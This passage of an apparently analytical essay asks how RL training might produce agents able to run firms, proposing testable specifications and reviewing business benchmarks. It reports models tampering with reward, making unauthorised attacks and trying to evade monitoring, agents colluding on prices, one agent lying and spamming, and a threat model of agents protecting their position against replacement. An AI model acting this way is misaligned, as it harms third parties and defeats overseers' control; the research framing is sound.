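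In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report wider generalisation in experiments on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

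These experiments weaken Cotra's claim that training gives a model no particular reason to develop good goals. Learning the reasons for good behaviour seems to affect how a model acts in quite different situations. The experiments don't remove her main worry, because a model that played the training game well would also do better on tests and audits. The methods also start from models trained on human text, so they may be less useful for the agents Byrnes has in mind.

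### A goal that outlasts the task

The least supported step in the argument for a takeover is currently the claim that training would give the system a lasting goal. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that its researchers knew to be hackable, and the model made unauthorised attacks in simulations, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But the researchers found no evidence that it had a goal of preserving itself or of getting reward after the episode ended. One would expect this from training in which nothing that happens after an episode affects its score.

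Present models seem to lack the inclination to protect their own position, but training on longer episodes could change that. Suppose a developer had enough feedback to train an agent to run a firm, with one reward after a year. The agent would earn more if it kept its access to money and computers and nobody replaced it before the year ended. Training would then reward it for protecting its position, as well as for skill at planning over a year, which is the ability the sceptic doubts. A shortage of year-long feedback therefore holds back both the ability and the inclination, unless persistence learned on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones.

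Present methods could produce a more limited threat much sooner. RL on long computer tasks already makes models able to break into networks, and flawed rewards on such tasks can make them reckless or willing to cheat. Anthropic's models did not need to plan a year ahead to attack someone else's systems.

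## How would one specify the mechanism so that it can be tested?

Cotra assumes that RL on varied tasks will keep working until a model can advance science by itself. A prediction this general is hard to test, because a failure could always mean that the model was too small or the tasks too few. To test it, one needs a *mechanism*, meaning a stated training process together with the reasons why it would produce the claimed ability. A complete specification names eight things:

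1. the starting model, and what it can already do
2. the supply of training tasks, and who or what creates them
3. the scorer that turns each attempt into a reward
4. the horizon of an episode and the number of episodes
5. the update rule that changes the system in response to rewards
6. the transfer claimed, meaning the untrained tasks on which the system should improve
7. the means of acting in the world, such as a browser, a bank account or employees
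8. a measurement that would count against the claim

If a claim omits any of these, something other than RL may explain a good result, and whoever made the claim may be able to explain away a bad one. Suppose a company announces that RL has taught its model to run shops. If the company doesn't name the starting model, the skill may have come from pretraining. If it doesn't disclose the training tasks, they may have included running shops, which would require no transfer. If it doesn't give a horizon or number of episodes, it can respond to every failure by promising longer training. If it doesn't disclose the update rule, others can't test whether copying good examples would have worked just as well. If it doesn't say beforehand which untrained tasks should improve, it can pick the ones that did. If it doesn't describe how the model carries out its actions, people may have done the difficult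 parts.

The scorer needs a more detailed definition than a word like "profit". Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Three models managed competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. A scorer that counted only profit would reward successful price-fixing, which is generally illegal for real firms.

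Even a well-chosen scorer may not be what caused an improvement. Yang and colleagues report that random rewards, or rewards for correct formatting alone, have improved some models, partly because of what they had already learned in pretraining. A careful test therefore includes a copy of the model trained on random rewards.

A mechanism can be specified in enough detail to test it without giving enough detail to build it. For example, "Supervised learning on about 100,000 known protein structures, scored by the error in each prediction" is enough to design a test of AlphaFold, but nobody could build AlphaFold from that sentence. Some people would prefer that nobody published even this kind of specification, in case it helped someone build a dangerous system. That worry makes more sense for working code or training data. AI companies already know that they need tasks and scorers.

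### Who supplies the rewards and the tasks

Yang and colleagues' survey helps describe the tasks and the scorer. It sorts training methods into five levels by what people must keep supplying during training.

- **L0:** People supply an answer, preference or judgement for each training task.
- **L1:** People put their criteria into a reusable judge, such as a reward model or a rubric, which can score many attempts.
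- **L2:** Rewards come mainly from other sources, such as the results of an action or agreement among the model's own answers. People still supply most of the tasks and environments.
- **L3:** The training process also generates or finds new tasks and environments, within goals and limits that people set.
- **L4:** Rewards, tasks, environments and the model adapt to each other in a lasting loop. People set the aims and safety limits, and check the results independently.

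DeepSeek's R1-Zero belongs at L0 in mathematics because every new problem needed a known answer, even though a program scored its answers. DiDi's booking agent, with its AI judge and written criteria, is at L1. Sony's table-tennis robot is at L2 because its rewards depended on what happened to the ball in a simulator that engineers built. SIMA 2 came close to L3 in the game ASKA, where one model proposed tasks and another scored them, but people made the game.

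At L3, the process has to create tasks of suitable difficulty. A common method rewards the task generator with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts at a task that succeed. The reward is 0.25 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.09 when a tenth do, and zero when all succeed or all fail. This reward favours tasks that GRPO can learn from, but doesn't measure whether they resemble anything in the real world.

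Yang and colleagues call L4 "an idealized loop". They discuss several systems that connect some of its parts, such as programs that improve together with their tests, but none "yet closes the entire learning loop". Each still depends on something fixed from outside, such as the rules of a game. In existing experiments with closed loops, models improved at first and then levelled off below models trained with correct answers.

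The ladder doesn't measure ability. AlphaZero became superhuman using rules that people had written. A system at L4 could still learn nothing useful if its judge and its task generator came to share mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore say that anyone who claims to have reached L4 should keep comparing the system's own rewards with fixed outside tests, and freeze one part at a time to see which parts matter.

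### Three candidates

The table fills in the specification for three ways training might produce an agent that can run firms. The numbers are rough guesses.

| Part | Direct training on real outcomes | Short tasks, then transfer and learning while working | Automated research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained model that can use office software | The same | Pretrained model that can finish research tasks lasting hours |
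| Supply of tasks | Real firms | Generated tasks in coding, accounting, forecasting, negotiation and other fields | Machine-learning problems |
| Scorer | Audited profit within the law | Programs, resolved forecasts, and AI judges that people check | Test results for a fixed amount of computing |
| Horizon and episodes | A year, with thousands of episodes at most | Minutes to a day, with millions of episodes | Hours to days, with up to a million episodes |
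| Update rule | RL on the result at the end of the year | RL during training, then notes and memory during use | RL at first, then whatever learning method the agents invent |
| Transfer claimed | From some firms to others | From short tasks to a year of running a firm | From machine-learning problems to learning about business |
| Means of acting | Bank account, email, contracts and staff | Test computers in training, then the same means as a real firm | A computing cluster, then the same means as a real firm |
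| Result that would count against it | After thousands of firms, the agent does no better than an untrained copy | Scores on short tasks rise but firms do no better | The new method needs as many examples of business as the old one |

Direct training requires the least transfer, but 10,000 firms would provide at most 10,000 bits of reward in a year. On Yang and colleagues' ladder, the rewards from direct training would be at L2. The short-task route would operate at L2 or L3, and the goal of automated research would be L4.

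A small version of the research loop is easy to specify. Fortune (2026) describes *autoresearch*, a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent runs one experiment after another. The agent is given something to optimise, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a text file that tells it what to do, what not to change and when to stop. Critics replied that AI companies had used similar loops for years under the name AutoML. The step from such a loop to a method that learns well in business is harder to specify, and Reed expects the approach to fail there.

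### Testing an agent that runs a firm

The route through short tasks is the easiest of the three to test now. One testable claim is that RL on short computer tasks, combined with notes the agent keeps while working, will make a model better at running a small online firm for a year. A developer could compare two copies of the same pretrained model, one with RL and one without, and assign firms to them at random. Both copies would get the same tools and starting money. The thresholds below are only examples, and the developer would have to set the actual ones before the test began.

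| Part | Quantity to measure | Result that supports the claim | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Share of firms that make money when the copy without RL runs them | About 20%, well below the trained copy's share | About the same as the trained copy's share |
| Supply of tasks | Firms' results after training on 10, 20 and 40 kinds of task, none of them running a firm | Results improve as the variety grows | Results stay flat |
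| Scorer | Agreement between the training scores and independent experts late in training | Stays above 90% | Falls while the training scores keep rising |
| Horizon and episodes | Trained copy's lead after one month, three months and a year, with a million training episodes of up to a day | The lead lasts or grows | The lead disappears after the first month |
| Update rule in training | Results of RL, imitation of successful attempts, and RL with random rewards, using equal computing power | RL with real scores does best | Another method does as well |
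| Learning while working | Errors in cash forecasts, and how often the agent repeats a costly mistake | Both fall during the year, but not in copies whose notes the developer erases | Neither falls, or erasing the notes makes no difference |
| Transfer | Difference between the copies in the share of firms that make money | At least 20 percentage points | Close to zero or negative |
| Means of acting | Number of times people step in, and the results of a simple fixed strategy with the same tools | Nobody steps in, and the agent beats the fixed strategy | People have to rescue firms, or the fixed strategy wins |

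A bad result in one row would not refute every part of the mechanism. If imitation worked as well as RL, for example, the claim about RL would be false, but skill would still have carried over from short tasks to firms.

The test needs far fewer firms than direct training would. If 20% of firms make money under the untrained copy and 40% under the trained one, about 80 firms for each copy would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $1,000 of capital each, the 160 firms would need $160,000, plus the cost of computing. Companies that spend billions on training could afford this, but the result would take a year.

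### First results from simulated firms

A simulated company can give a quicker answer. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models control of a software company for 500 simulated days. Each started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash left at the end. An agent could set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It had to estimate how satisfied customers were and how much they would pay from sales records and social media. Fixed rules with some randomness determined nearly all the results, so an agent could not succeed by making empty promises to another language model.

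Only three models finished any of their three runs above $1 million. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million, but each also went bankrupt at least once. A simple strategy with mostly fixed settings and no language model finished with $15.8 million. The comparison favours this strategy, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best. The strategy is still a useful standard, because an agent that can't beat it has gained little from its ability to adapt.

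Three runs are too few for most of the comparisons needed in a specification. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in two of three, but if those were their true rates, detecting the difference reliably would take more than 30 runs of each model. Such tests often use few runs. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop, used 48 runs for eight models and two kinds of agent software, an average of three per combination. The scores in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* are averages of five simulated years.

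*CEO-Bench* also shows why a specification should include the time horizon and the software through which the agent acts. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting balance, so the long horizon was not the only difficulty. However, 50 days leaves little time to earn back the cost of finding customers. In another experiment, they replaced their own simple agent software with Claude Code for Claude Fable 5 and with Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models then took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. A trained agent could therefore appear to beat an untrained one just because it had better software.

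A final balance doesn't show which skill an agent lacked. Chen and colleagues therefore asked the agents every week to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that did badly. Tracking these errors for a whole year would be an easy way to measure learning. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulated year of online selling, scores six abilities separately, including negotiation, avoiding fraud and learning over a long period.

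*Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off that limits all these tests. Real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, while simpler simulations are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business hard. An agent that fails in a simple simulator probably isn't ready to run a real firm, but success there would be weaker evidence that it is ready.

### First results from real firms

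AI agents running real businesses have already shown weaknesses in learning while they work. Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, where people served the customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first weeks the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. An Andon Labs employee explained that the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar problem at a San Francisco shop, where the AI manager forgot a staff policy it had written.

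Good notes might let an agent learn on the job. *YC-Bench* (2026) offers a way to test this because it keeps only the last 20 turns in the agent's context during a simulated year. An agent that doesn't write down which clients cheated it can lose money to them again once those turns are gone. Counting these repeated losses, with and without notes, would separate what the agent learned on the job from skill the model already had.

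Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests newer models on real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, but no human help. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

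Profit was a poor measure over such a short period, because an agent that did nothing would have won. New firms often lose money for months, and the test had no human founders for comparison, so it is weak evidence that these models can't run a business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an even shorter test. Bottleneck Labs gave the model an existing phone app, some money and 24 hours, and told it to grow the business "as much as possible, now". The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue, and the agent lied and sent spam. A specification should score such conduct as well as financial results.

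None of these tests compares copies of a model that differ only in their training, so none can show whether RL on short tasks helps with running a firm. The developers of the leading models could make that comparison. They could also name a few kinds of work they left out of training. Outsiders could then test whether the models' skills transfer to that work, without needing to know how the developers trained them on everything else.

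### Must anyone state a mechanism in advance?

One reply to the sceptic is that before GPT-3, hardly anyone could have explained how learning to predict the next word would enable a model to translate, do arithmetic and write programs. Someone who refused to believe in these abilities until they heard a mechanism would have been wrong. The lack of a complete specification today is therefore only weak evidence that no training process can produce a superintelligence.

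Researchers could have specified much of GPT-3 before they trained it. They knew that they would start from random weights, train on an enormous amount of text, and score the model by the probability it gave to each next token. They could also have chosen a broad set of tasks it wasn't trained on and predicted that it would improve on them. They couldn't have foreseen which abilities would appear, or when. Someone proposing a mechanism therefore doesn't have to explain how every future ability will arise, but does have to describe the training and name a result that would prove them wrong.

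Some surprises have also been failures, as when DeepMind's agents did not carry skill from one Atari game to the next. An appeal to unforeseen abilities would have been wrong in that case, and we can't use one to predict whether running a firm will turn out more like writing programs or more like Atari.

A different reply is that a theory can be true without making predictions about the near future. In a discussion on the forum page of paulfchristiano, one participant compares belief in a *fast takeoff*, a very rapid rise in AI abilities, to belief in plate tectonics. Neither belief determines how much money AI systems will make before the takeoff, and the participant doesn't think less of either for that. This is a fair point about predictions on unrelated subjects, but plate tectonics does predict some things, such as how far continents move each year, which satellites can measure. A theory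 of how training will produce a superintelligence should also have some consequence that we can check before the superintelligence exists.

The sceptic has to meet the same standard. The claim that present methods will never produce good real-world planners covers every possible combination of tasks, scorers and update rules, so no single failure can establish it. To make it testable, the sceptic could agree in advance that a 20-point lead in the comparison of firms would refute the premise that skill requires a great many scored examples of the same activity. A sceptic who would dismiss this result because online shops were too easy should name a harder kind of firm before the test begins.
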